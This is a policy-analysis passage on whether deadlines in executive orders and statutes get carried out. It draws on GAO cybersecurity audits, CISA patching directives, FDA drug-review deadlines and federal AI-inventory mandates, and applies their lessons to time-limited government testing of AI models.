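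Whether anyone uses these powers depends partly on how the president writes the order. Government Executive's *Sometimes, Executive Orders Are No More Powerful Than Tweets* (2019) compared two new orders about agency guidance. One assigned OIRA, the OMB office that reviews rules, to check some new guidance documents. That order had "a fighting chance", according to the article, partly because OIRA's staff are mostly long-serving officials. The other set deadlines without making clear who would enforce them, and the article described it as unlikely to change agencies' behaviour. President Biden revoked both orders in January 2021, so there was little time to test either prediction.

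Vacant posts can also stall an order. The Intercept's *Trump Assigned Himself an Awful Lot of Homework That Isn't Getting Done* (2017) described an uneven record on the reviews President Trump ordered in his first months. The article attributed this partly to the fact that he was slow to fill political posts, which left agencies short of people to do the work.

### How often agencies carry out orders

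In *Executive orders are not always effective*, Kennedy (2014) used twenty years of data to estimate that the average probability of an agency implementing a given order was 2.5 percent. The probability was higher when the order named the agency responsible and when an ideological ally of the president led that agency. Kennedy found no significant effect from how decentralised an agency was or from its general political leaning.

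The 2.5 percent figure should not be read as the share of orders that agencies obey. Most of what agencies do is hard for researchers to observe, so any such study needs a visible sign of implementation. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) counted an order as implemented if an agency issued a final rule in response. By that standard, an agency that appointed an official, wrote a plan and built a test laboratory would not have implemented the order. If the earlier study used a similarly narrow sign, it missed most of the work that AI orders require.

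The differences between agencies are more informative. Kennedy and Rudalevige found that agencies more insulated from the president responded less to orders the White House had drafted without consulting them. The specificity of the directive and the agency's capacity to comply also helped predict the response. The finding on capacity makes the AI orders harder to judge. If capable agencies are the ones that respond, a good result after a deadline may reflect capacity the agency already had.

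### The 2021 cybersecurity order

Cybersecurity is a useful comparison for AI safety because both need scarce technical staff and repeated testing. Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, gave agencies many dated tasks to improve the security of federal computer systems. GAO examined 55 of the order's 115 provisions. Those 55 told OMB, the standards agency NIST, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue guidance and oversee the other agencies. CISA also has tasks under the June 2026 AI order. GAO director Marisol Cruz Cain told Federal News Network that GAO chose these 55 provisions as the most foundational.

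GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) found that the three bodies had fully completed 49 of the 55 by March 2024 and partly completed five, while the last one did not apply. This is a high rate, but the count came nearly three years after the order and does not show how many were completed on time.

The agencies that had to act on the guidance did less well. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) examined 23 large civilian agencies in August 2023. All 23 had substantially completed the preparation steps in CISA's guide to handling cyberattacks, and 16 reported that software for detecting attacks covered at least 80 percent of their computers and other devices. But OMB had also given the agencies until that month to reach the highest level of logging, which means keeping the records that investigators need to trace a break-in. Only three had reached it, and 17 were at the lowest level, "not effective".

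Agencies did best at preparing plans, worse at installing software, and worst at logging, which requires storage, staff and daily upkeep. Logging may have been the hardest of the three tasks, so the pattern doesn't prove that the order favoured paperwork. It does show that central bodies can complete nearly all their guidance while most agencies still lack the capability it describes.

Agencies told GAO that they lacked staff, among other problems. In three of the five recommendations in its 2024 report, GAO asked OMB to show that it had worked out the costs of sharing threat information and discussed with agencies the resources they needed for detection and logging. OMB is the office best placed to press other agencies, but by November 2024 it had supplied no evidence that it had done so.

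GAO could do little except keep its recommendations open. It had told 19 agencies to meet the logging requirements in full, and as of May 2026 none had given it enough evidence to close its recommendation. That month OMB replaced the logging memorandum with a new one. Some of the 19 may have improved a great deal since 2023, but the old standard ended before GAO could confirm that any had met it.

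### Patching to a measured deadline

CISA also sets its own deadlines through binding operational directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 19-02* cites a federal statute as the authority for issuing them, so revoking an executive order leaves that power in place.

The first directive, in May 2015, gave agencies 30 days to fix any critical flaw that government scanners found in their internet-facing systems. Agencies received weekly reports on their flaws. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) reviewed the results, including these figures from the scans.

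| Year beginning 21 May | Critical flaws fixed within 30 days | Median days to fix | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| 2017 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

The improvement after the first year was large and lasted through a change of president. The directive's full effect is uncertain because no figure exists from before it was issued. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, blamed the fall in the last year on a 35-day government shutdown that sent many of the responsible staff home.

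The shutdown probably explains only part of the drop from 85 to 61 percent in the share of flaws fixed on time. It could directly delay fixes only for flaws found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it, a 65-day period that made up 18 percent of the year. If scanners found flaws at a steady rate and agencies fixed none from that period on time, the share would have fallen to about 70 percent. A backlog after staff returned may account for the rest. The scans revealed the decline, which a plan published in 2015 could not have done. In April 2019 a new directive cut the limit for critical flaws to 15 days.

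In November 2021, another directive (CISA, 2021) set time limits for fixing flaws that attackers were already exploiting and created a public catalogue of them, to which CISA regularly adds new entries. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, reported for CISA that the share of these flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent at federal agencies and by 31 percent among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service. The second group had no binding deadline, so the difference suggests that the duty itself had an effect. But the groups also differ in money and staff, and CISA was assessing its own programme.

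Goldstein and colleagues also reported that organisations fixed catalogued flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws. That comparison is weaker evidence, because CISA lists a flaw only if a patch or other remedy exists. Outside evidence supports the first comparison. The security firm Bitsight found that federal agencies were 63 percent more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's dates, according to Proteus Cyber's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others*. About 40 percent of the other organisations met them, which implies a federal rate of about 65 percent.

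One-off tasks under the directives had mixed results. In 2016 agencies got 45 days to secure vulnerable network equipment. They had fixed about half of it after six months and finished two years late, partly because they had to replace a lot of old hardware. CISA could not scan inside agency networks, so it relied on what agencies reported. A 2017 directive to remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky went much faster. Agencies had 90 days to begin removing it, and by April 2018 all of them had reported that they had removed it or never had it. The job was easier, since 10 of the 12 agencies that GAO examined closely had found none on their systems. Congress also banned the software by law in December 2017.

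Regular measurement, then, seems to help with work that agencies can do quickly and scanners can check automatically. It helped much less with work that needed experts. DHS was supposed to lead in-depth security assessments of the government's most important systems, but it completed only 61 of the 142 required in fiscal year 2018 and 73 of 142 the next year. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is closer to those assessments than to an automatic scan for missing patches.

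## Drug-review deadlines at the FDA and the safety of last-minute approvals

Drug review gives the most direct evidence on whether a deadline lowers the quality of a safety decision. Experts review each drug by a due date, and the drug's record after it goes on sale gives some indication of whether they missed a danger. Unlike most presidential deadlines, those at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also came with money to hire more reviewers.

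### The 1992 bargain

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no effective time limit for reviewing new drugs. Critics complained more about slow approvals than about the drugs it rejected. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the agency, Congress and interest groups. Drug companies would pay fees to fund more FDA staff, and patients and companies would get faster decisions.

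The FDA had six months to review a priority drug, meaning one that improves significantly on existing treatments or has no satisfactory alternative. It had 12 months for a standard drug, which fell to 10 after Congress renewed the law in 1997. The goal is to meet these deadlines for 90 percent of applications. No law compels the FDA to meet them, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that if the agency missed them, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff. Once a review had missed its deadline, the FDA had much less reason to hurry, because the drug could no longer count towards the goal.

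The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

### Approvals pile up before the date

To see whether the deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour, Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the approval rate in each month of review among drugs still waiting, controlling for staff numbers and differences between the largest companies. Under the six-month deadline, the rate for priority drugs was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen to roughly a twelfth of its sixth-month level. Before the law, the rate had been unusually low in the sixth month.

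Standard drugs provide the best evidence that the deadline itself caused the surge. When the deadline was 12 months, approvals peaked in the twelfth month, and when it moved to 10 months, the peak moved to the tenth. A general trend towards faster reviews would not have followed the deadline so closely. Approvals fell less sharply after the deadline than they rose before it. The approval rate for priority drugs was still high in the seventh month, perhaps because some reviews ran over by only a few days.

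### Later safety problems, and a dispute over the data

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved close to the FDA's review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems. They counted drugs that the FDA later withdrew or gave a boxed warning, the label's most prominent alert to a serious risk. These made up 14 percent of the drugs approved close to the deadline and 3 percent of the others.

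The FDA immediately objected that it could not replicate the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and FDA official Douglas Throckmorton pointed out that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. In July, Carpenter published corrected figures and admitted that the team had omitted four or five boxed warnings, but said that the FDA's records had missed many too. The corrected rates were 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others.

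The conclusion held after the correction, but it rested on very few drugs. The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Errors in a handful of records could therefore matter a great deal. If four of those 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been about 11 and 7 percent. The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently, since only 28 percent of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected data, not a vast majority, fell near the deadline.

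The 2012 article covered 337 drugs submitted from 1993 to 2006 and compared those approved in the deadline month or the month before with all the others. It adjusted for the disease treated, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year. The last column below gives the approximate 95 percent range implied by the published standard errors.

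| Event after approval | Last-minute approvals compared with others | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A form of the drug discontinued | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last is not. The ranges are so wide that the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Carpenter and colleagues also compared last-minute approvals with closely matched drugs. Results varied somewhat with the method, but no version showed significantly fewer problems among last-minute approvals.

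The proposed explanation is that deadlines rush the end of the review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and may consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications and that the agency rushed to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. There is weaker evidence that last-minute approvals in particular skipped this step, since the result was statistically significant in only one of two models. If rushed labels are the problem, even a drug that deserves approval can do harm, for example because its label sets too high a dose or leaves out a dangerous interaction.

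Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed the 2012 results in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported clear errors in the data and obvious confounders that the analysis had left out. After they corrected the data and added plausible controls, the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's 2008 letter to the journal, so both sides were defending earlier positions. The loss of significance does not show that the effect is zero, particularly with so few withdrawals to count. But an effect that depends on the choice of controls is weak evidence that deadlines multiply safety problems several times over.

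A boxed warning at the time of approval is one possible confounder. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that drugs approved with such a warning, or after priority review, were more likely to have serious problems later. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, explained in its report on the research that priority drugs treat more serious illnesses, so doctors accept more inherent risk. The main 2012 analysis controlled for priority status but not for a warning at approval. If riskier drugs take longer to review, more of them will be approved close to the deadline, and they would have had more safety problems whenever the FDA approved them.

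The 2017 study also concluded that reviewers may have been unable to foresee the later problems from the data they had, in which case extra time would not have helped. However, the researchers tested only easily quantified information. A hurried reviewer may well miss other kinds, such as a worrying detail in an application that can run to 100,000 pages.

### The December rush

Drug approvals also cluster around dates unrelated to the user-fee law. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that 18.6 percent of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea fell in December, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also surged at the ends of months and before major holidays, including the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and the week before Lunar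 New Year in East Asia.

As far as the researchers knew, no country formally judged its regulators by their output for the calendar year, and the FDA counts its approvals by a fiscal year that ends in September. The researchers think regulators simply want to clear their desks. Drugs approved during these surges had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death, even after the researchers allowed for disease, year and other differences. The problems were worse for drugs approved in Decembers when regulators were catching up on a slow year. The December drugs did not seem more novel or difficult to review, and in the American data companies did not appear to time their applications to get a December decision.

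This finding supports the idea that hurry makes reviews worse, and it comes from a rush that a drug's own review deadline doesn't explain. The evidence is still observational, and reports of side effects depend partly on how many people take a drug. The finding also suggests that abolishing a formal deadline would not end last-minute work, since regulators create deadlines of their own.

### Why a rational reviewer would lower the bar

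Deadlines can cause mistakes even when reviewers are careful. *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) presents a mathematical model of a perfectly rational reviewer who repeatedly chooses between approving a drug and waiting as evidence arrives. Some evidence is gradual, such as monthly blood pressure readings, and some is sudden bad news, such as a patient's heart attack. Approval is hard to reverse, so waiting is worthwhile while new evidence could change the decision.

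Waiting becomes less valuable as the reviewer learns more. The variance of the reviewer's estimate of a drug's quality after *t* months is

V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

where *s* is the variance at the start and σ² measures how noisy a month's evidence is. If *s* is 4 and σ² is 12, the variance falls from 4 to 1.33 in the first six months, but only from 1.33 to 0.8 in the next six. The reviewer therefore starts with a high bar for approval and gradually lowers it.

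A deadline adds a reward for approving the drug by a certain date, or equivalently a penalty for being late. The reward lowers the bar for approval until that date, after which the bar returns to its previous level. Suppose the evidence gives a drug a score of 7, and the reward has lowered the bar from 8 to 6. The drug would pass on the last day before the deadline, but a day later the same evidence would fall short and the reviewer would have to wait for better results. The model therefore predicts a cluster of approvals before the date, a gap just after it, and a second cluster later.

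Suppose ten sound drugs and two harmful ones are under review. With no deadline, reviewers approve the sound drugs after 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 months. They never approve the harmful ones, because the evidence against them mounts. If reviewers are rewarded for approving a drug by month six, they accept weaker evidence. In the sixth month they approve the five fastest sound drugs, along with one harmful drug whose early results happened to look good. The other five sound drugs miss the deadline and are approved when they would have been without it.

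The average review of a sound drug falls from 12 months to 10, but review times become less predictable. Their variance rises from 6 to 17, and their standard deviation from about 2.4 months to 4.1. On average, half the drugs take 6 months and half take 14, and this gap contributes ½ × ½ × 8² = 16 to the new variance. The spread within the two clusters adds only 1. Carpenter and Grimmer show that a deadline can raise the variance under a wide range of conditions, though not always.

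Whether the deadline was worthwhile depends on how many people the drugs save and kill. Patients get five sound drugs a combined 20 months earlier. If each of those drugs saves 50 lives a month, the deadline saves 1,000 lives. It then does net harm only if the harmful drug kills more than 1,000 people before the FDA withdraws it. Carpenter and Grimmer propose the same kind of comparison and don't conclude that deadlines do more harm than good.

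Choosing the right reward is difficult. In simulations, increasing the reward barely changed the rate of wrong approvals when the reward was small or very large, but raised it steeply over a narrow range in between. Politicians who tried a modest reward, saw no harm and increased it could get many more wrong approvals than they expected.

The model leaves out parts of a real review. It assumes that evidence arrives at a fixed rate however busy the reviewer is, so it can explain approval on thinner evidence but not a carelessly written label. It also implies that a later deadline produces at least as many wrong approvals as an earlier one, because the reward keeps the standard for approval low for longer. But a later deadline should help if the main danger is that staff have no time to read the file. The reviewer in the model can only approve or wait, whereas the FDA can also meet its target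 by turning an application down, which sends the work back to the company.

FDA data fit the model's prediction about timing fairly well. Between 1988 and 2002, the average approval time for priority drugs fell by more than five months, but approval times varied more from drug to drug. After the law, approval times formed two clusters, with a sharp spike at six months. Carpenter and Grimmer treat this evidence as only suggestive because the FDA nearly doubled its staff over the same period.

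### What the money did and what the date did

The law as a whole probably brought patients useful drugs sooner. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to figures KFF Health News cited. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that the average number of approvals after priority review more than doubled after the law passed, though later programmes to speed up approval may have contributed. There is also no clear sign that new drugs in general became more dangerous. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no statistically significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the law.

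These before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the fees, because both began at the same time. The timing analysis by Carpenter and colleagues partly separates them. They estimate that each additional employee at the drug centre raised the monthly rate of approval by about 0.1 percent, a tiny effect that becomes large with a thousand more employees. More staff was associated with faster approvals overall, while the deadline determined the month in which approvals bunched.

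The last-minute approvals and the others all came after 1992, when the FDA was collecting fees, so a general increase in staff can't explain why the last-minute group had more safety problems, although differences between the drugs might. Boxed warnings didn't change overall, but that doesn't contradict the difference between the groups. Extra reviewers may have improved the typical review while the deadline made hurried ones worse, leaving the average about the same. No one has tested that explanation directly.

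The harm is just as hard to measure. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews at the end of the year, at the end of the month and before holidays cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, a rough calculation that leaves out patients who benefited from the same drugs. They note that if regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried approval may be closer to the right decision than a slow one. Even then, relaxing the standard only for drugs that happen to come up for approval in December would make little sense.

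By the five tests set out earlier, the FDA's drug reviews show both evaluation and oversight capacity. The FDA has its own staff and steady funding, companies must hand over their data to sell a drug, reviews recur constantly, and the agency can refuse approval. Congress renewed the fee law in 1997, 2002 and 2007, so the funding outlasted the politicians who created it. But the FDA could already review and refuse drugs before 1992, and the law expanded that system by using fees to pay for more staff. The deadlines pressed staff to decide sooner, and the FDA had a strong reason to meet them because it risked losing the fees. A president can set similar deadlines by executive order but needs Congress to provide the money.

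### From drug reviews to AI tests

The comparison with AI testing is loose, partly because the FDA can miss a review deadline and keep the drug off the market until it decides. Under an arrangement like the 30-day access window in the June 2026 order, AI testers could have a fixed period with a model and no power to delay its release. The greater danger would then be that they run out of time to find a fault, rather than that they lower their standard to meet the deadline.

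The FDA also starts with far more evidence than AI testers do. Human trials of a drug typically last five to ten years, and the company submits the results before the review clock starts. AI testers may have to produce much of their evidence themselves after they get access, so losing two weeks may mean that some tests never take place, whereas drug reviewers would have less time to read existing results. The drug studies compare decisions at different points in reviews lasting many months, so they can't show how much AI testers would gain from 60 days instead of 30.

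Mistakes are also easier to count in drug regulation than in AI testing. Doctors and manufacturers report side effects, and the FDA can add a warning or withdraw the drug. Even with these records on more than 300 drugs, researchers disagree about whether last-minute approvals are less safe. A testing body that examines a few dozen AI models, with no agreed measure of later harm, would struggle to detect a similar effect in its own work.

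As one remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose that drug regulators set aside some of the approvals from their busiest periods for a second review before making them final. Testers who had to rush their evaluation of an AI model could likewise examine it again, even after its release, if they still had access to it and someone was willing to act on what they found.

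## The first AI orders and what agencies did with them, 2019 to 2022

Between February 2019 and December 2020, two executive orders from President Trump and a statute from Congress gave federal agencies instructions on AI with deadlines. Most of the deadlines in the second order and the statute fell after President Biden took office. Biden left both orders in force, and agencies spent two years working through them.

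### What the three mandates required

The Trump administration's Executive Order 13859 (2019) was mainly about research and economic leadership. It told agencies to treat AI as a research priority, open more of their data to researchers and reduce barriers to using AI. It came closest to addressing safety when it asked NIST, the standards agency, to plan federal work on technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. OMB had to advise agencies on regulating AI, and agencies with regulatory powers then had to submit plans for following that advice.

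Executive Order 13960, signed in December 2020, set out nine principles for the government's own use of AI (Federal Register, 2020). Under one of them, agencies must regularly test their AI applications and should be able to switch off any that don't work as intended. The order set no deadline for testing, but it did set deadlines for a use-case inventory, which is an agency's list of the AI systems it uses or is developing. Agencies then had to plan how to fix or retire any application that violated the principles, and "strive" to carry out the plan within 180 days, "subject to existing resource levels". The order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, independent regulators, AI research and AI built into common commercial products.

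Congress passed the AI in Government Act later that month as part of a large spending law. The act required a federal job category for people who work on AI and guidance on how agencies should buy and use it.

The table shows the main duties and what outsiders could find by November 2022. OPM is the government's personnel office, and GSA handles much of the government's property and purchasing.

| Who | Task | Due | Found by November 2022 |
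|---|---|---|---|
| **2019 order** | | | |
| OMB | Ask the public which federal data would help AI research | May 2019 | Done, about two months late |
| NIST | Plan for AI technical standards | August 2019 | Done that month |
| White House AI committee | Report on cloud computing for AI research | August 2019 | Done in November 2020 |
| OMB | Memorandum on regulating AI | August 2019 | Done in November 2020 |
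| Agencies that regulate | Plans to follow the memorandum | May 2021 | 5 of an estimated 41 |
| **2020 order** | | | |
| Each agency | Name a responsible official | January 2021 | Unclear |
| OPM | List job-rotation schemes that could spread AI skills | January 2021 | Unclear |
| Chief information officers' council | Instructions for inventories | February 2021 | Done in October 2021 |
| OMB | Public roadmap for AI policy | June 2021 | Not done |
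| Each agency | Inventory, repeated every year | 180 days after the instructions | 17 of 78 |
| Each agency | Plan to fix or retire faulty AI | 120 days after the inventory | Unclear |
| **The Act** | | | |
| OPM | Plan for an AI job category | May 2021 | Not done |
| OMB | Guidance on buying and using AI | October 2021 | Not done |
| Each agency | Plan to follow that guidance | April 2022 | Not done |
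| OPM | The job category and a staffing estimate | July 2022 | Not done |
| GSA | AI Center of Excellence | No date | Done |

Several of these deadlines depended on earlier ones. If the chief information officers' council had issued its instructions on time, agencies would have finished their inventories by the end of July 2021 and published them by the end of November. The council was eight months late, and the agencies' 180 days to finish their inventories started only when it issued the instructions. The first inventories were therefore due in March 2022, and no agency had missed a deadline before then. The delay also postponed the plans to fix or retire faulty systems.

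### Searching for public proof

Most of the findings in the last column come from Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. They read the texts line by line and listed every instruction that an agency "shall" do something. They excluded one task that was not yet due, which left 45. Some had a deadline, some required a product but had no deadline, and others were ongoing duties to "consider" or "pursue" something.

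They then looked for public evidence that agencies had completed each task. A task with a deadline counted as implemented even if the agency finished late, and as not implemented if the agency should have left public evidence but hadn't. If nothing required the agency to publish, the researchers usually marked the task unknown. They resolved doubtful cases in the agencies' favour.

| | Requirements | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
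|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| 2020 order | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

(These counts follow the article's appendix, because two column headings in its summary table are the wrong way round.)

Agencies had verifiably completed 27 percent of the requirements and clearly failed to complete 16 percent. Outsiders couldn't tell whether agencies had completed the remaining 58 percent.

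The deadlines seem to have made little difference. Agencies had verifiably carried out 7 of the 26 dated tasks and 5 of the 19 undated ones, or about a quarter of each. Lawrence and colleagues note that dated tasks did better within the two executive orders (7 of 22 against 4 of 17), but two fewer confirmed dated tasks would erase that difference. All seven clear failures were dated tasks, as one would expect, since undated tasks have no deadline to miss.

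### The statute did worse

Agencies met none of the four duties for which the Act set deadlines, even though it was a statute and not an order from a departed president. Its one confirmed success was GSA's AI centre, which already existed when Congress required it. The evidence that Lawrence and colleagues cite for the centre is an article from August 2020, four months before the Act passed.

The comparison is fragile because it includes only six requirements. Two offices also account for all four failures. OPM was responsible for the job category and the plan for it, and agencies could not write plans to follow OMB's guidance until OMB issued it. These tasks were also larger than most in the orders. A new job category, for example, affects hiring across the government.

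The work was late even though the statute was legally binding. A lawsuit was unlikely, because it is hard to think of anyone harmed concretely enough by a missing job category to sue.

The Act had the advantage of remaining in force. In a later statute (reproduced by CustomsMobile), Congress told OMB to consider the 2020 order's principles when it wrote the overdue guidance. OMB had met most of the guidance requirement by May 2024, more than two years late. By then OPM had produced its staffing estimate but still had not created the job category.

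### Five plans and a form full of "None"

OMB issued its memorandum on regulating AI two weeks after the 2020 election. It gave agencies a template with questions about their legal powers over AI, the information they collected from companies, the barriers their rules created and any new rules they planned. Agencies had to post their answers by May 2021.

Lawrence and colleagues searched for the plans of 41 agencies and found five. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI, 32 collections of information and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, yet its plan counts as published too. Energy's answer may have been correct, since a department can have little power to regulate AI, but a reader can't tell whether anyone there checked.

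The Department of Transportation published nothing, although it oversees the safety of aircraft and cars. Its omission is more worrying than that of, for example, the Federal Maritime Commission, which was also among the 41 agencies.

The figure of 41 is an estimate, because the order applied to agencies chosen by the heads of a White House committee, who never published their choices. The researchers asked a member of the committee for the list and got no answer. The true number may be smaller, which would make the 88 percent failure rate too high. But an agency that didn't know whether it was on the list could hardly be blamed for missing the deadline, and the White House couldn't easily enforce it.

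### Who published an inventory

Lawrence and colleagues looked for the inventories at the web address that agencies were supposed to use, through a general web search, through each agency's own search box and on the government's AI website. The result depends heavily on which agencies one counts, and the figures below treat each department and its sub-agencies as one agency.

| Group | Bodies | Published | Share |
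|---|---|---|---|
| All that the order seemed to cover | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| More than 400 employees | 37 | 16 | 43% |
| More than 400 employees and known to have used or considered AI by 2019 | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| Major agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act | 22 | 17 | 77% |

The Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 covers the main departments and a few other large agencies and gives OMB closer control of their finances. The first and last rows imply that all 17 inventories came from these agencies and none from the other 56 bodies.

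In August 2023 an OMB spokesperson offered a reason, saying that 2023 was "the first year small agencies have been required to join this process", according to FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*. Neither the order nor the council's instructions exempted small agencies. But if OMB wasn't asking them for inventories in 2022, the 77 percent figure is a better measure of how agencies respond to a request.

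### What the inventories left out

An inventory is a weak safety measure even when complete, because listing a system doesn't test it. Many of the early inventories were also incomplete. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory omitted the facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses to check travellers entering and leaving the country, although the agency had published six privacy assessments of the system and built a website about it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development declared that it had no AI, although a 2020 report had identified a prototype chatbot there.

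Some of this was probably confusion. The order's definition of AI was broad, and its exemption for research was hard to apply to a project still in development. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses, all from three offices, though a fourth office had said in 2020 that it had more than 60 AI projects. Lawrence and colleagues find the list implausibly short, but some of the fourth office's projects may have been exempt research.

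A few entries contained evaluation results. The immigration service described a model for catching fingerprints that the FBI would reject, with enough detail for an outsider to judge the trade-off. It estimated that the model could catch 98 percent of them and might have saved 42,763 repeat appointments in 2020, but that prints would have to be retaken in 11 percent of encounters. In its entry on a system that ranks tips from the public, the FBI noted that it could test the system but gave no results.

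GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of 23 major civilian agencies, systematically checked their inventories for fiscal year 2022. Twenty agencies listed about 1,200 uses in total, of which only about 200 were in operation, and three said they had none. Five of the 20 inventories had all the required information for every entry. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not stating whether a system was planned or running, and two included systems that their agencies later decided were not AI.

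### When no public trace meant no work

A search of public sources can't show whether an agency did nothing or did the work without publishing it. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, for instance, had filed its inventory on an internal government site by August 2023 but had not published it. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the difficulty of finding the documents is itself a failure of mandates meant to inform the public.

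GAO's audit offers a better check because the auditors could use agencies' internal documents, the inventories agencies had sent to OMB and interviews with officials. They assessed compliance with 18 requirements from the same three mandates and OMB's memorandum. Of the 23 agencies, ten had met all the requirements specific to them, 12 had met some and one was exempt. This looks better than the Stanford count, partly because GAO examined only major agencies.

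But where GAO could check a task that Lawrence and colleagues had marked unknown, it often found that the task had been done late or not at all. OPM's list of job-rotation schemes was due in January 2021, but OPM told GAO that it had made the list after asking agencies for data in June 2023. GAO also had to tell at least six agencies, including Commerce, Health and Human Services and Homeland Security, to write the plans for fixing or retiring AI that broke the order's principles. Of the tasks with deadlines, only this one could have led an agency to switch off a system.

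The unknown category therefore probably contains more unfinished work than the researchers' generous rules implied. But the tasks GAO checked aren't a random sample of the 26, and many of the others were so vague that even an auditor with full access would struggle to tell whether an agency had carried them out.

### What changed after the findings

Lawrence and colleagues released their results in December 2022. Education, the Treasury and GSA had no inventory in November, but by July 2023 they and several other agencies had published an inventory or an explanation. The criticism may not be the only reason, since the second annual round was approaching anyway.

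The new documents were uneven. FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that’s a problem*, published in August 2023, found that the Small Business Administration's new inventory listed no AI, the same month the agency publicly described using AI to vet loan applications. The Department of Transportation had listed air traffic staff using ChatGPT to help write code, then deleted the entry as an "error" when reporters asked about it. The first inventory had a deadline, but the council's 2023 instructions for the second gave no public due date.

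The White House did not comment on that article, but OMB later answered further questions. It acknowledged "issues with reporting" and said that an agency without AI must post a statement saying so. This clarification came more than two and a half years after the order and settled an ambiguity that Lawrence and colleagues had complained about. Around the same time, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, told FedScoop that it had not yet named a responsible official, which the order had required within 30 days.

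OMB missed the 180-day deadline that an earlier president had set for its roadmap, and GAO recommended that OMB publish it. OMB disagreed, arguing that President Biden's October 2023 order had superseded the task by setting out OMB's AI duties and their deadlines. GAO accepted this argument and marked the recommendation as implemented in July 2024.

### Too few experts, or too little attention?

Lawrence and colleagues blame weak capacity made worse by unclear instructions. Agencies lacked technical staff, committed leaders and money, and had to work out for themselves what counted as AI and whether the rules applied to them. By one estimate they cite, fewer than 2 percent of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60 percent went into industry. NIST delivered its standards plan in the month it was due, but it was already doing standards work.

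The study did not measure any agency's staff or budget, so the link to capacity is an inference. That inference is weaker for simple tasks, since an agency doesn't need machine-learning experts to ask its offices what software they use. If Education and the Treasury could publish within months of being criticised, they had probably lacked motivation more than ability. The record of the major agencies also suggests that motivation matters, since OMB watches them most closely, although they also have the most staff.

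Lawrence and colleagues also mention that agencies may put less effort into orders they don't expect to last. Trump signed the 2020 order a month after losing the election, and its confirmed rate was 13 percent, compared with 39 percent for the 2019 order. But agencies also had nearly two more years to work on the 2019 order, and if durability were their main concern, the statute should have done best.

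### The five tests

These mandates added few identifiable resources. The 2020 order required agencies to fix faulty AI with existing resources. Its clearest addition was an AI track in an existing fellowship programme, which brought outside experts into agencies for limited periods.

The inventories did little to give testers access to AI models or their data. Several agencies compiled them by asking their offices to report AI uses. This process provided no such access, and the lists depended on what each office chose to mention.

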